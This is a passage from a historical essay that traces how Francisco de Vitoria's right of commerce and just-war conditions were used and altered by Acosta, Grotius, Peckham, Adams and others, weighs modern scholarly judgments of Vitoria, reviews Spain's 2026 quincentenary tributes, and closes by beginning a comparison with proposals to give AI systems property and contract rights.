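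The link with Salamanca is Juan de Ovando, who directed the drafting and presided over the Council of the Indies, the royal body that governed Spanish America. He had studied law at Salamanca, and he had Las Casas's manuscripts brought to the Council. This is good evidence that the Council had access to Las Casas's arguments, and it makes some knowledge of Vitoria very likely, but it does not show that either man's writings produced a particular article. The Valladolid debate had also made these arguments familiar to royal officials, and the Crown had its own reasons to control conquerors who behaved like independent lords.

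The storming of Acoma, a town on a high rock in what is now New Mexico, showed what "pacification" could mean. Juan de Oñate was colonising the region under the ordinances. In December 1598 a party of his soldiers stopped at Acoma for food, and the townspeople killed the officer in charge and about a dozen of his men. Oñate followed the procedure and asked learned men what made a war just, but the men he asked were friars on his own expedition. They answered with the usual scholastic conditions, including a ruler's authority, a just cause and a right intention. His soldiers then stormed the town, killed several hundred people and took the survivors prisoner, and Oñate sentenced many of them to twenty years of servitude. A court in Mexico City later convicted him of using excessive force.

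### Alonso Sánchez and the invasion of China

After founding a colony in the Philippines in 1565, Spaniards began applying the argument to Ming China, which they could not plausibly call uncivilised. China admitted some foreign traders at its ports but kept foreigners out of the interior, and several Spaniards in Manila thought this a reason for war. *De Indis* was known in Manila, partly through the first bishop, Domingo de Salazar. Egío counts him among the pupils of Salamanca who adapted its teaching to Asia.

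The best-known advocate of war was Alonso Sánchez, a Jesuit who had been to China twice. In 1586 the colonists sent him to Spain with a plan that asked Philip II for ten or twelve thousand European soldiers, who would be joined by Japanese and Filipino troops. *China, una prolongación de la polémica sobre el Nuevo Mundo*, an article on the dispute, groups him with the royal official Juan Bautista Román. Both men argued that war was justified because the emperor and his officials obstinately closed the country to foreigners and their ideas. The article puts Acosta, the Augustinian friar Juan González de Mendoza and the humanist Pedro de Valencia on the other side.

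José de Acosta, a former head of the Jesuits in Peru, was in Mexico when Sánchez arrived there on his way to Spain. On 15 March 1587 he signed an opinion against the war. He also wrote a longer reply to Sánchez's grounds for war, and both papers are in his *Escritos menores* ("Minor writings"). Catto (2011) notes in *Una cruzada contra la China* that the two Jesuits both relied on Vitoria's theory of just war but reached opposite conclusions.

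Acosta began with the people who judge whether a war is just. According to Zorrilla's (2018) *Consideraciones sobre la doctrina del derecho de guerra de José de Acosta*, he held that they must know both the law and the facts and, above all, have prudence. He warned that laymen who wanted the war for their own ends tended to falsify reports and twist what theologians had written. Vitoria had worried about imaginary causes of war, but Acosta's concern about informants was more practical because the king was on the other side of the world.

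He then took the four causes that the war party alleged.

**China kept out even peaceful foreigners.** Acosta agreed with Vitoria that peaceful travellers have a natural right to pass through any country. But he denied that China wronged the Spaniards in particular, because it treated all nations alike and did not meddle in other people's lands. He thought China was also entitled to protect itself, and that the kingdom's great age suggested the policy worked. He added that the Chinese did trade, since they admitted merchants to some ports and visited foreign ports themselves.

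Acosta's best argument was that the Chinese had good reason to fear the Spaniards. Vitoria had supposed that the Spaniards were harmless and that the Indians did not yet know it. But by 1587 the Chinese knew that in ninety years the Spaniards had become masters of vast nations where they had first arrived to trade. Acosta pointed out that Vitoria himself had recognised that people with a just fear of foreigners do them no injury by excluding them, and so give no cause for war.

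Acosta slightly stretched Vitoria's position here. Vitoria had excused frightened people who attacked the Spaniards, but he still held that the Spaniards were in the right. Acosta held that a reasonable fear cancelled the injury, so the foreigners had no grounds for complaint. His argument from equal treatment also departs from Vitoria, most of whose proofs would apply even to a ruler who shut out everybody. It agrees with Molina, who held that a people could refuse trade.

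Acosta accepted that a state may go to war to avenge injuries. But he thought the Chinese wrongs against Spanish and Portuguese traders that he had heard of were too small to count as an offence to the king of Spain, let alone to justify war on so large a kingdom. Many seemed to come from the same reasonable suspicion. They were also committed by private persons against private persons, and the Spaniards and Portuguese might have been at fault too. Even if the wrongs had been serious, the king would have had to ask the Chinese ruler to punish his own people and repair the damage before going to war. Acosta was applying Vitoria's rule against war over slight wrongs, and he usefully added that a ruler must first formally demand redress.

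**China hindered the preaching of the Gospel.** Vitoria had allowed war where nothing else would let missionaries preach in safety. Acosta thought soldiers would defeat this purpose, because their cruelty would leave people with a lasting hatred of the faith. If the king sent captains and soldiers to China, he wrote, they would be no more restrained than earlier ones had been, and Spain would be lucky to find a Cortés to lead them.

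**Officials had mistreated Chinese converts.** Like Vitoria, Acosta thought this could in principle be a good cause for war, but he set three conditions. The war must not do the faith more harm than it prevented, all peaceful means must have failed, and the only purpose must be to defend the converts. He said the war party itself would have admitted that it chiefly wanted to rule China and take its wealth. The converts must also have suffered because they were Christians, not for some other, possibly fair, reason. He saw no sign that they had suffered for their faith, since the Chinese respected the European missionaries who lived among them.

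Acosta expected two objections. The first was that on his principles Spain could never make war on unbelievers. He did not find that absurd for newly discovered peoples, as opposed to Turks or Moors, especially where the purpose of the war was to preach. The second was that Christianity would never have taken root in Mexico and Peru without a conquest. He conceded that this might be true, but distinguished the good that God draws out of evil from what He orders people to do.

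The second reply was awkward for Acosta, who had spent years in Peru. Zorrilla notes that Acosta's book on converting the Indians treated the crimes of the early conquest as a matter that time had closed, and defended the encomienda. Acosta could say that starting a new unjust war was different from undoing an old one, much as Vitoria had thought it too late for Spain to leave. But he applied Vitoria's conditions most strictly when defending a country that Spain had not conquered.

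His defence of China also depended partly on its powerful empire, rich cities and laws. He allowed that some barbarians might be so inhuman that Christians had to subdue them before dealing with them, but he excluded the Chinese for these reasons. According to *Defender of the Indians or Satan's tool?*, he thought there was a positive duty to impose some political order in regions like Amazonia, whose peoples he believed had no law, king or fixed home. He also defended a Christian prince's right to build forts in pagan territory to protect trade and preaching. His reasoning therefore gave less protection to peoples with few institutions that a European would recognise than it gave to China.

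Philip II did not invade China. The theologians were only part of the reason, since he was already preparing the fleet that he sent against England in 1588. Still, Acosta had shown that someone could accept the right to travel and almost everything else in Vitoria's sequence without finding a justification for war, as long as he considered the strangers' past conduct.

### Grotius and the Dutch East India Company

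In February 1603 the Dutch captain Jakob van Heemskerck captured the *Santa Catarina*, a Portuguese ship, in the Straits of Singapore. Its cargo sold in Amsterdam for more than three million guilders, nearly as much as the English government's yearly revenue. Portugal claimed the sole right to sail to the East Indies and trade there. Since 1580 it had shared a king with Spain, and the Dutch were in revolt against him. The Dutch East India Company needed a legal defence of the capture and asked Grotius, who was twenty-one, to write one.

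Hugo Grotius wrote a long treatise that he never published. In 1608, while the Dutch were negotiating a truce with Spain, the Dutch East India Company's Zeeland branch asked him to print something on the right to trade, and he took one chapter from the treatise. It appeared anonymously in 1609 as *Mare Liberum*, or *The Free Sea*.

Grotius started from the rule that the people of every country may sail to every other and do business there. He argued that God had spread goods unevenly over the earth so that people would need one another, and had supplied winds to carry them in every direction. He quoted the same line of Virgil about the barred beach. He also cited Vitoria for the view that the Spaniards would have had a just cause of war if the Americans had forbidden them to travel, live or trade in America, or to share in what is common.

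The wording of that citation matters because it could be a verdict on the conquest or a hypothesis about it. In Richard Hakluyt's old English translation, Grotius first says that these "also were just causes of war to the Castilians against the Americans", as though the Indians had given such causes. A modern version, *The Freedom of the Seas* (2016), has him say that the Spaniards could have shown such reasons "if they really were prevented". Grotius needed only the rule, so he did not have to settle the facts about America.

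Grotius also rejected the titles that Vitoria had rejected, in almost the same order. He argued that the Portuguese had not acquired Java, Sumatra or the Moluccas (the Spice Islands, in eastern Indonesia) by discovery, because these islands had their own kings and laws. Nor could the pope have given them the islands, because he had no worldly power over unbelievers. The inhabitants, he wrote, were clever and needed no guardian. He repeated Vitoria's comparison with Indians landing in Spain. He added that the Portuguese paid tribute to the local rulers and asked them for permission to trade, which owners do not do. Since the rulers had given permission, the Portuguese could not claim that a refusal gave them a just cause for war.

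Quoting Spaniards was good tactics for Grotius. He said he was appealing to the principal Spanish authorities and to Spain's own laws, and the king of Spain could hardly dismiss Vitoria, whom his grandfather Charles V had consulted.

The dispute was also a much easier case for the right of commerce than the one Vitoria had discussed. In America the Spaniards claimed a right against a host who might not want them. In the East Indies, on Grotius's account, Dutch merchants and Asian rulers both wanted to trade, and Portugal was stopping them. Anyone who thought that a host may refuse could still agree that Portugal may not refuse on his behalf. Pagden argues that Vitoria's successors came to treat free exchange as the only legitimate dealing between peoples, and so prepared the way for a world community based on trade to replace territorial empire. This part of Grotius's book fits Pagden's description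 well.

But Grotius dropped two of Vitoria's limits. Vitoria had let the pope reserve the American trade to Spaniards for the sake of the missions, while Grotius denied that a papal gift could give Portugal any such privilege in Asia. More importantly, Vitoria had allowed only a sovereign to go beyond defence and avenge a wrong. In the unpublished treatise, Grotius argued that the capture would have been lawful even if the war had been a private one, as David Armitage explains in his introduction to *The Free Sea*. In the printed book he added that people may resist anyone who obstructs their trade "even without expecting any public authority". This change was valuable to a company with armed ships six months or more from home, because an injured merchant could now judge his own case instead of having to persuade a king, as Vitoria had required.

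Spain and the Dutch signed a twelve-year truce in 1609, and Rome put *The Free Sea* on its list of prohibited works the following January. Lawyers in Scotland, England, Portugal and Spain wrote replies. English merchants gave the most telling answer in 1613, when Grotius came to London as a delegate to a conference on the Indies trade. They quoted his book against the Dutch, who were now keeping them out of the Moluccas. The Dutch answered that the islanders had promised by treaty to sell their spices only to the Dutch East India Company, in return for protection against Portugal.

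A free seller can make such a contract, so the answer was not absurd. But the company also enforced its contracts by war. It had begun by defending the freedom of Asian peoples to trade with anyone, yet in 1621, after years of quarrels with the Banda Islanders over their sales to other buyers, it conquered their islands, the world's main source of nutmeg. Its forces killed, starved or deported most of the population.

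### George Peckham and the English colonies

Hakluyt, who translated *The Free Sea* into English, had also reprinted an earlier pamphlet that applied Vitoria's argument to North America, Sir George Peckham's *A True Reporte*. Peckham was a Catholic gentleman who had bought rights to a large tract of land there from Sir Humphrey Gilbert. Queen Elizabeth had licensed Gilbert to settle countries that no Christian ruler possessed. Gilbert claimed Newfoundland for her in August 1583 but drowned on the way home. Peckham published the pamphlet later that year to attract investors for another voyage.

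Peckham wrote that Christians may travel to the countries of the "savages" and stay there, because the law of nations prescribes fellowship between human beings. He said that since the Creation, and again since Noah's flood, all men had agreed that ambassadors should be safe, the sea should be common, prisoners of war should become slaves, and nobody should drive strangers away.

Peckham did not name Vitoria in this passage, but he gave the same four examples as *De Indis*, in the same order and with the same reference to the Flood, which is very hard to explain as a coincidence. He also altered what he borrowed. Vitoria had supposed that most of mankind might have agreed, and made the rule about strangers conditional on their having done so. Peckham stated as fact that everyone had agreed.

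Peckham also followed Vitoria's steps. He thought the English should begin with friendly signs and presents. If the inhabitants used force to stop them landing or trading, the English could defend themselves and build forts. If that did not bring peace, they could march out, subdue their enemies and take possession of their towns. Peckham left out Vitoria's rule that visitors must stop at self-defence when people resist out of fear. He also did not expect a prince to hear advice about each wrong, since Elizabeth had licensed Gilbert before anyone had met the people concerned.

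Peckham also argued that Christianity and instruction in farming and crafts would more than compensate the inhabitants for any land they lost. Vitoria had thought that conversion benefited the Indians, but he never suggested that it compensated them for their land. Chief Justice Marshall, in the opinion that Tyler reprints, remarked drily that Europe's rulers "found no difficulty in convincing themselves" that such an exchange was fair.

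Peckham's colony failed for lack of money and settlers, but the case still matters because he borrowed directly from Vitoria without citing him. A search of English colonial writing for Vitoria's name would miss this borrowing and understate Vitoria's influence, but counting arguments that merely sound like his would overstate it.

### John Quincy Adams and the war with China

John Quincy Adams, the former U.S. president, made such an argument in a lecture to the Massachusetts Historical Society in late 1841. Britain was then at war with China. The Chinese government had for decades confined Western merchants to the port of Canton, where they had to deal with a small group of licensed traders. It had also banned opium, which British merchants brought from India in ever larger quantities. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu made the merchants give up more than twenty thousand chests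 of opium and destroyed it. Britain sent a fleet the next year.

Most Americans who followed the war thought it a crime in defence of smugglers. Adams told his audience that Britain had the righteous cause. He blamed the war on the kowtow, the prostration that the Chinese court expected of foreign envoys, and on the claim behind it that China would trade with other nations only as a lord with his vassals. In his view opium was no more the cause of the war than the tea thrown into Boston harbour had been the cause of the American Revolution.

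Adams's reasoning was in places very close to Vitoria's. He held that trade is both a natural right and a duty, and like Vitoria he appealed to the commandment to love one's neighbour. But he did not rely on Vitoria. He argued against Vattel, who had let each nation decide for itself whether a particular trade suited it. Adams thought this left nothing of the duty.

He granted that a people who do not accept the Christian commandment are bound to trade only so far as they agree to. The Chinese did not accept it, so by his own premise they were free to refuse trade, yet he called China's system an outrage on the rights of human nature. This was less of a problem for Vitoria, because he did not rest the right of commerce on Scripture alone.

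Britain's case was weak on Vitoria's conditions in a way that Spain's had never been, because its merchants were selling a harmful product. Vitoria gave the right to trade only to merchants who did not harm the country, and the Chinese government had said for a century that opium harmed China. China refused opium but still allowed other trade through one port, as Spain had limited its own American trade. Britain did meet some of the conditions, since its government authorised the war and had sent embassies to Beijing in 1793 and 1816 to ask for better terms. But a dispute about ceremony is a slight wrong, and Lin's seizure of contraband was arguably not a wrong.

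The leading American review of the day declined to print the lecture. The lecture's argument had no effect on the war, which Britain won. Under the Treaty of Nanking in 1842, China opened five ports, ceded Hong Kong and paid twenty-one million silver dollars, part of it for the destroyed opium. The United States obtained similar trading rights by treaty two years later, without fighting.

Lawyers who named Vitoria in this period could cite him for reasons other than the right of commerce. In 1856 the English jurist Sir Travers Twiss praised him and Soto for their courage in defending "the right of the oppressed" against Church, Crown and their own countrymen. *Defending Empire* notes that Twiss was also paid to defend Leopold II of Belgium's occupation of the Congo.

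| User | Claim | Vitoria named? | Conditions kept or dropped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles V, letter of 1539 | Nobody may debate the royal title without permission | No, though probably meant | Dropped the duty to hear advice | Debate resumed within a year |
| Charles V, New Laws of 1542 | Indians may not be enslaved; explorers may only barter | No | Stricter than Vitoria on captives | Revolt in Peru; partly withdrawn |
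| Philip II, Ordinances of 1573 | Spaniards may settle by "pacification" | No | Kept persuasion and limited defence; dropped the host's power to refuse | Settlement and war continued, as at Acoma |
| Sánchez, 1586 | China's closed borders justify invasion | Yes | Kept the right to enter; passed over fear and proportion | No invasion |
| Acosta, 1587 | China has done Spain no sufficient wrong | Yes | Kept nearly all, and extended the exception for fear | No invasion, though Spain was also busy elsewhere |
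| Grotius, 1609 | Portugal may not stop the Dutch trading with willing peoples | Yes | Dropped the need for a sovereign's authority | Dutch trade grew, then became a monopoly by force |
| Peckham, 1583 | The English may trade and settle in America, by force if resisted | No, but copied closely | Kept the order of steps; dropped the exception for fear | No colony |
| Adams, 1841 | China's terms of trade justify Britain's war | No | Dropped the rule that trade must do no harm | Defended a war that opened five ports |

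## Whether Vitoria restrained the conquest or justified it

Sánchez used Vitoria's arguments to call for a war on China, and Acosta used them to oppose it. Modern scholars disagree just as sharply about Vitoria. Some regard him as the conscience of the Spanish empire and a founder of international law. Others think he gave colonial conquest its first respectable legal theory.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what Vitoria intended, what his rules would permit a prince who followed them, and how other people used them. His letters and dealings with the court bear on the first question, the wording of his lectures on the second, and later citations on the third, but evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. Peckham copied Vitoria forty-four years after the lecture to attract investors, which proves nothing about what Vitoria wanted. Likewise,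 Vitoria's horror at the massacres does not prove that his rules would have prevented them.

### How Vitoria became a founder

For a long time few people outside theology read Vitoria. The Spanish international lawyer Pablo Zapatero Miguel, in a chapter of Beneyto and Román Vaca's *New Perspectives on Francisco de Vitoria* (2014), says that Vitoria almost vanished from the history of ideas for three centuries. Zapatero blames the wars of religion and the "black legend" of Spanish cruelty. The first historians of the law of nations concentrated on Grotius, although he had quoted Vitoria extensively. Interest in Vitoria's ideas on the law of nations revived only in 1816.

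Koskenniemi explains why the revival was slow. The men who made international law a profession in the 1870s were mostly liberal Protestants who despised Spain's record in America. Several of them advised King Leopold II on his ventures in the Congo, which they saw as a civilising mission. In the 1880s the Belgian historian Ernst Nys showed them that Spain, too, had produced critics of the conquest whom they could admire, at Salamanca.

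James Brown Scott, the founder of the American Society of International Law, did the most to spread this view. He edited the series in which Bate's translation of Vitoria appeared. According to an abstract in Legal History Blog's *De la Rasilla del Moral on De Vitoria* (2012), his work helped re-establish Vitoria between the two world wars as the father of international law. In *The Spanish Origin of International Law* (1934), Scott presented Vitoria as a conscientious writer who opposed his own country's excesses for the good of humanity.

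Several passages support Scott. Vitoria held that the Indians were true owners in both public and private matters, that discovery gave Spain no more claim to their land than they would have had to Spain if they had discovered it, and that the whole world is in a sense one commonwealth. Most of this support comes from the first part of *De Indis*, but later in the lecture Vitoria used the same law of nations to explain how the Indians could lose their land. A law that applies to everyone therefore does not necessarily protect the weaker side.

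Calling Vitoria the "founder" of international law raises a separate difficulty, because Jeremy Bentham coined the term "international law" only in 1780 and Vitoria never proposed an institution to make or enforce such a law. Fernández Sánchez, in *¿De verdad Francisco de Vitoria fue el padre del derecho internacional?* ("Was Vitoria really the father of international law?"), credits him with the idea of a *totus orbis*, a world community, but suspects people may have misunderstood him. Someone can also accept Vitoria as a founder without admiring him. Anghie (2005), in *Francisco de Vitoria and the colonial origins of international law*, starts from the traditional view that the discipline goes back to Vitoria's lectures, and argues that it therefore began with conquest.

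### What Vitoria intended

The best evidence of Vitoria's intentions is his 1534 letter to Miguel de Arcos about Peru. In its strongest passage, quoted by Salas (2012) in *Francisco de Vitoria on the Ius Gentium and the American Indios*, Vitoria wrote that he would not swear to the innocence of the "Peruvian adventurers" even for the archbishopric of Toledo, the richest in Spain, and would rather his tongue and hand withered. Salas sees the furious letter and the calm lecture as parts of a single defence of the Indians, which Vitoria made in the only way open to a professor.

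The letter is good evidence of Vitoria's views because he was writing privately to his superior. In it he objected to the war in Peru and its profits, but not to Spanish rule as such, and he took for granted that the emperor could conquer the Indies. This counts against the idea that he added the valid titles to his lecture only to protect himself. If he had secretly thought that Spain could never have a good title, he would probably have told Arcos so, or at least not assumed the opposite.

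The opening of the lecture is more cautious. *Defending Empire* points out that Vitoria did not accuse Ferdinand, Isabella or Charles of bad faith, since they had followed the advice of learned men. He was asking about the legal facts. Pagden, who wrote that study, still thinks Vitoria knew his question would cast doubt on empires besides Spain's.

Charles seems to have trusted Vitoria. On 31 January 1539, the month of the lecture, he wrote to consult him about the Indies, and in April he asked him to choose twelve priests from among his pupils to send to New Spain. He ordered the friars at San Esteban to stop debating his title to the Indies only in November. Vitoria was therefore an adviser whom the Crown used and sometimes found inconvenient, rather than a dissident or a propagandist.

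*Francisco de Vitoria and the Postmodern Grand Critique of International Law* (Zapatero Miguel, 2017) answers Vitoria's modern critics with documents that include both letters from Charles to Vitoria. Zapatero is glad that near-worship of Vitoria has gone out of fashion, but he objects to a newer story in which Vitoria and others invented international law as a mere instrument of colonial oppression and it has remained one ever since. The writers he cites include Anghie and the Kenyan jurist Makau Mutua. Zapatero sets Vitoria in his own period and calls him "an honourable moderate thinker of his time".

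Zapatero's defence of Vitoria's character fits the evidence. Vitoria rejected the Crown's main title when he could have stayed silent, and nothing in his letters suggests that he was looking for a cleverer way to take land. But an honourable man can write rules that do great harm, so the defence leaves much of Anghie's argument unanswered.

Vitoria was more moderate than Palacios Rubios or Sepúlveda, but he allowed Spain more than some of his own friends did, so the standards of his time excuse him less than they seem to. Carranza denied in 1540 that anyone could compel a united people to listen to preaching. Cano rejected the argument from travel in 1546, and Soto later denied that foreigners could dig for gold without the inhabitants' consent. All three were Spanish Dominicans who knew Vitoria's work.

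### What the rules permit

Salas concludes that the conditions Vitoria set for a just war were "wholly lacking in the Indies", so the conquest as Spaniards were carrying it out was morally unjustifiable. This is right for Peru, and Vitoria said much the same in his letter, but it is less certain for Mexico. Vitoria thought that Spaniards could fight to stop human sacrifice, and could share in a victory with an ally such as Tlaxcala if the ally's cause was just, but he never examined whether the war in Mexico had met his conditions. He also said in January that he did not doubt that the Spaniards had needed some force to continue preaching, though he feared they had used too much.

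Salas also leaves out Vitoria's view that, even if the conquest had been unjust, the king could not lawfully give up the administration of the Indies entirely, because so many Indians had become Christians. A Spaniard could therefore accept everything in Salas's article, regret the war, and still defend Spanish rule.

Scholars who distrust the rules usually point to what Vitoria counted as a wrong. Gregg (2024), in *Vitoria's cosmopolitan potential realized*, quotes an earlier writer's summary that Vitoria allowed force abroad only in response to an injury, and not for every injury. But Vitoria counted the obstruction of trade and preaching as injuries, which gave Spain causes for war against people who had never attacked it.

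Anghie's objection goes deeper, because he thinks that even Vitoria's defence of the Indians worked against them. He first made the argument in an article of 1996:

1. Vitoria showed that the Indians had reason.
2. Because they had reason, they could know the law of nations, and so it bound them.
3. But that law, in Anghie's view, consisted of European standards presented as universal ones, and Indian customs did not match them.
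4. The Indians were therefore bound to break the law, and whenever they did, Spain had a cause for war.

On this reading, Vitoria recognised the Indians' reason and rights only to make them answerable to rules that they were sure to break.

The third and fourth steps are weakest for travel and trade. The Indians were not certain to break those rules. Atahualpa let the Spaniards cross his country and sent them food, and Vitoria claimed that Indian peoples regularly admitted one another. Nor were the rules Spanish customs that Vitoria called universal, since no European king kept them. Castile itself kept the French away from its gold and out of its American trade.

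Anghie's argument is stronger when applied to religion. A people whose rites required human sacrifice could not obey Vitoria's rule without giving up the rites, and he said that their unanimous approval made no difference. A ruler who saw converts as a threat to his authority was also likely to break the rule against punishing them. Readers who think Vitoria was right to condemn the sacrifices can still object that he made a foreign king the judge and let that king replace the Indians' rulers if he could not otherwise end the killing.

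Both of Vitoria's accounts of the Indians could justify Spanish rule. If they were rational, the law of nations bound them and Spain could punish them for breaking it. If they were as incapable as some travellers said, Spain could perhaps govern them as wards. Vitoria refused to commit himself to the second argument, but others could still use it.

Anghie goes too far, though, when he argues that an Indian ruler could never wage a just war. Vitoria's example of Tlaxcala makes sense only if an Indian people can have a just cause. In June Vitoria defined a state by its own laws, council and magistrates, and did not say that it had to be Christian. By those rules, the Inca's surviving commanders could have gone to war with Pizarro to recover the gold and punish the massacre, and Vitoria's rules on what a victor may take would have applied to them as they did to Spaniards. Vitoria did not draw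 this conclusion, but he did write that Atahualpa's people had done nothing to deserve attack, which is most of what the conclusion requires.

A more general reply to Anghie is that a law that gives people no duties is unlikely to protect them either. Vitoria used the law of nations to defeat the claim from discovery, whereas Palacios Rubios, who thought the Caribbean islanders had no civil society, concluded that they had no property. The Indians were better off with rights and duties than with neither, but they had no say in what the duties were or whether they had broken them.

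Gregg focuses on this difference between equality in words and equality in practice. He quotes Vitoria's comparisons with the French, and agrees that by analogy the Indians had as much right to enter Spain as the Spaniards had to enter America. But France was nearly Spain's equal in power, and the American peoples were not. Only the Spaniards had ships that could cross the Atlantic, so only they could use the right to visit the other side. Gregg adds that Vitoria supported the rule with the words of Christ, which meant nothing to the Indians, and did not think Spaniards were bound by anything in the Indians' own traditions.

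These are good criticisms, but Gregg bases some of his others on a misreading of the lecture. He says Vitoria let the Indians have ownership but not jurisdiction, the authority to make and enforce law. But Vitoria concluded that they had public as well as private dominium. Gregg also says Vitoria gave the Indians nothing like the Spaniards' right of self-defence. Yet Vitoria held that frightened Indians who resisted were innocent, and compared them with the French defending Burgundy.

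Gregg wants to keep Vitoria's idea that all peoples are equal and to drop the theology. He proposes that people should regard human rights as human constructions rather than part of a fixed human nature, because no people would construct itself as inferior. That is probably true, but a people can easily construct its neighbours as inferior, as Sepúlveda did with the Indians. Gregg replies that people who see such ideas as human inventions are more likely to respect other peoples' versions, though he admits there is no guarantee. Vitoria's approach had one advantage here, because he held that the Indians owned their land by nature, whether or not anyone in Castile agreed.

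### Defence, property and informal empire

Pagden thinks the Salamanca theologians examined the empire and in the end defended it. He explains that European lawyers had long held that war was lawful only in defence. Rome had got round this by fighting on behalf of its allies. Spain could hardly claim to be defending itself against people it had never heard of, so anyone who wanted to justify the conquest had to present a war of occupation as a war of defence.

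Under Vitoria's right of commerce, a ruler who turned away a merchant wronged him, and a king who went to war on the merchant's behalf was responding to an injury. This explains why the right appealed to people who wanted land or trade, though it does not show that Vitoria proposed it for that reason.

In 1763 Samuel Johnson said that he loved the University of Salamanca because it had told the Spaniards that their conquest was unlawful. Pagden replies that the university "never went that far", though some of its members came close. Cano and Soto came closer than Vitoria. Still, "defended" suggests a service that the Crown wanted, and the Crown kept citing the papal grant, which all three had rejected, as its main title. Its 1680 law code for the Indies also mentioned "other just and legitimate titles" without listing them. These could have included Vitoria's, but the wording is too vague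 to show that they did.

Koskenniemi accepts that the Salamanca theologians helped shape both the humanitarian and the colonial sides of international law, but thinks historians have concentrated too much on territory and war. In his view, the school's main legacy was its ideas about private rights, which covered ownership, sale and contractual obligations. Europeans could use these ideas to order their dealings with other peoples without governing them, and he says this "informal empire" outlasted the formal ones.

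Vitoria's teaching lends this argument considerable support. Vitoria treated dominium as a right that individuals have, explained how land could pass into private hands without a formal agreement, and let the first taker keep unclaimed gold and pearls. The history of the Dutch East India Company, which enforced its spice contracts by war, also fits the argument.

Roman lawyers had written about property and contract for more than a thousand years before Vitoria. To show that Salamanca's version was the one that mattered, a historian would have to trace particular doctrines from its lecture rooms to the merchants and courts that used them. Grotius is one such link. Adams's reasoning in his lecture on China often resembles Vitoria's, but the lecture is not a link of this kind. Ownership could also be a defence against empire, as when Vitoria used it to reject Spain's claim by discovery.

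Koskenniemi also writes that the scholars' influence on Spanish colonial law was "undeniable and persistent". His first example is Soto's statement in 1535 that he did not know by what right Spain held its new lands. The statement is good evidence of Soto's views but not of what legislators did.

*Vitoria and Us* (Koskenniemi 2014) discusses how historians can be true to the people they study and still say something relevant to the present. Koskenniemi hoped they could do so without Eurocentrism, worship of great men or the assumption that international law is always a force for progress. Spain's celebrations of 2026 were a hard test of that hope.

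### The quincentenary of 2026

Vitoria won his chair at Salamanca on 7 September 1526, and Spain marked the 500th anniversary throughout 2026. On 5 June the university gave him a posthumous honorary doctorate. More than two hundred doctors in academic dress walked from the old lecture halls to the Dominican house of San Esteban, where he is buried.

The philosopher María Martín Gómez gave the speech in Vitoria's honour. El Español's *El "Sócrates hispano" ya es doctor honoris causa* (2026) reports that she described him as the founder of international law and explained that people called him the "Hispanic Socrates" because he published no book while he taught at Salamanca. According to Salamanca24horas' *Francisco de Vitoria 'revive' en Salamanca y es investido doctor 'honoris causa'*, she was careful not to present him as beatific or unreachable, or as a glory of the fatherland.

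Pablo Carlos Sicouly, the Dominican friar who accepted the degree, made two larger claims, reported in Europa Press' *Francisco de Vitoria, 'honoris causa' de la USAL a título póstumo*. He credits Vitoria with helping to win recognition of the full human and legal dignity of everyone, including the indigenous peoples of America, and with being the first to think of the world as a community founded on natural law rather than force. The first claim is fair if it concerns Vitoria's arguments about ownership. The second is harder to accept, because Vitoria's world community had no court, and its members enforced its law by war, with each injured prince judging his own case.

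Three days later Pope Leo XIV (2026) addressed the Spanish parliament. He credited Salamanca, and Vitoria in particular, with raising the question of the value of every human being and the moral limits of power. He also admitted that society "and the Church itself" had not always lived up to these insights. He was more candid than most of those paying tribute, but he still blamed others for failing to live by the ideas, whereas Anghie and Gregg find part of the fault in the ideas themselves.

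On 21 September the province of Salamanca awarded Vitoria its gold medal with the support of every political group on its council. El Español's *La provincia de Salamanca rinde tributo a Francisco de Vitoria* (2026) calls him an unshakeable defender of "defenceless peoples", but that is hard to reconcile with his statement that the Indians might in part be governed like slaves.

King Felipe VI presided over the main event on 23 November at the Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences in Madrid. Infobae's *El rey destaca la vigencia del pensamiento de Francisco de Vitoria* (2026) reports that he called Vitoria's work a "luminous source" of thinking about government for the good of all citizens. He said officials should apply its lessons to the rest of the world as well as to their own people.

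The academician Emilio Lamo de Espinosa made the claim that best fits the scholarship, that the school was remarkable because its members belonged to the monarchy's own institutions and yet examined its legal titles to expand. They asked by what right Spain was conquering, not merely whether it was doing so cruelly. This agrees with Pagden's account of Vitoria's question. Montesinos had asked it first, in 1511, and Vitoria later described several ways Spain might answer it.

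Vitoria defended the Indians' rights to life and property and their right not to be forced to convert. The philosopher Adela Cortina said that thinkers who defended these rights had "without doubt" anticipated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the Declaration of 1948 forbids slavery, whereas Vitoria allowed a victor in a just war to enslave captives. It also gives everyone freedom of religion, while Vitoria held that Christians could fight for the chance to preach and gave missionaries of other faiths no such right.

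Juan Manuel Corchado, the rector of Salamanca, told the same session that few empires had stopped to ask whether they were just, and that "Spain did", Salamanca24horas reports. He had some grounds for this, but it would be more accurate to say that some Spaniards asked and that their king sometimes listened. The Crown consulted theologians at Burgos after Montesinos's sermon and at Valladolid in 1550. Yet when friars at Vitoria's own convent raised the question in 1539, Charles told them to stop.

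The people these three speakers praised also disagreed among themselves. Soto allowed the Spaniards less than Vitoria did on both gold and preaching. Yet the speakers often credited "the School of Salamanca" as a whole, and Koskenniemi similarly says that Soto's views on the Indians were indistinguishable from Vitoria's. Praise for the school's defence of the Indians often fits Soto, Cano or Carranza better than it fits Vitoria.

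Nobody quoted in the three press accounts of the session, by Infobae, Salamanca24horas and Libertad Digital, mentioned that Vitoria had also set out grounds on which Spain might lawfully conquer the Indies, though the speakers may have said more than the journalists reported. The omission matters most for a remark by Pablo Lucas Murillo de la Cueva, a senior judge, that Vitoria's defence of the native peoples should encourage Spain to manage immigration in a way that respects newcomers' dignity and preserves the country's own balance. In *De Indis* the newcomers were the Spaniards, and the native peoples were their hosts. Vitoria's right of commerce would better support a modern migrant's case, because it lets a harmless foreigner enter a country, live there and trade unless its ruler has a good reason to keep him out.

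## Comparison with legal rights for AI systems

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now discuss whether future AI systems should be able to own property and trade, and whether people would keep their property once such systems existed. The systems might be much more powerful than the owners they dealt with, as the Spanish were in the Indies.

### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. They aim to protect humans, and they leave aside whether an AI system can suffer. They note that corporations already have these rights without being human.

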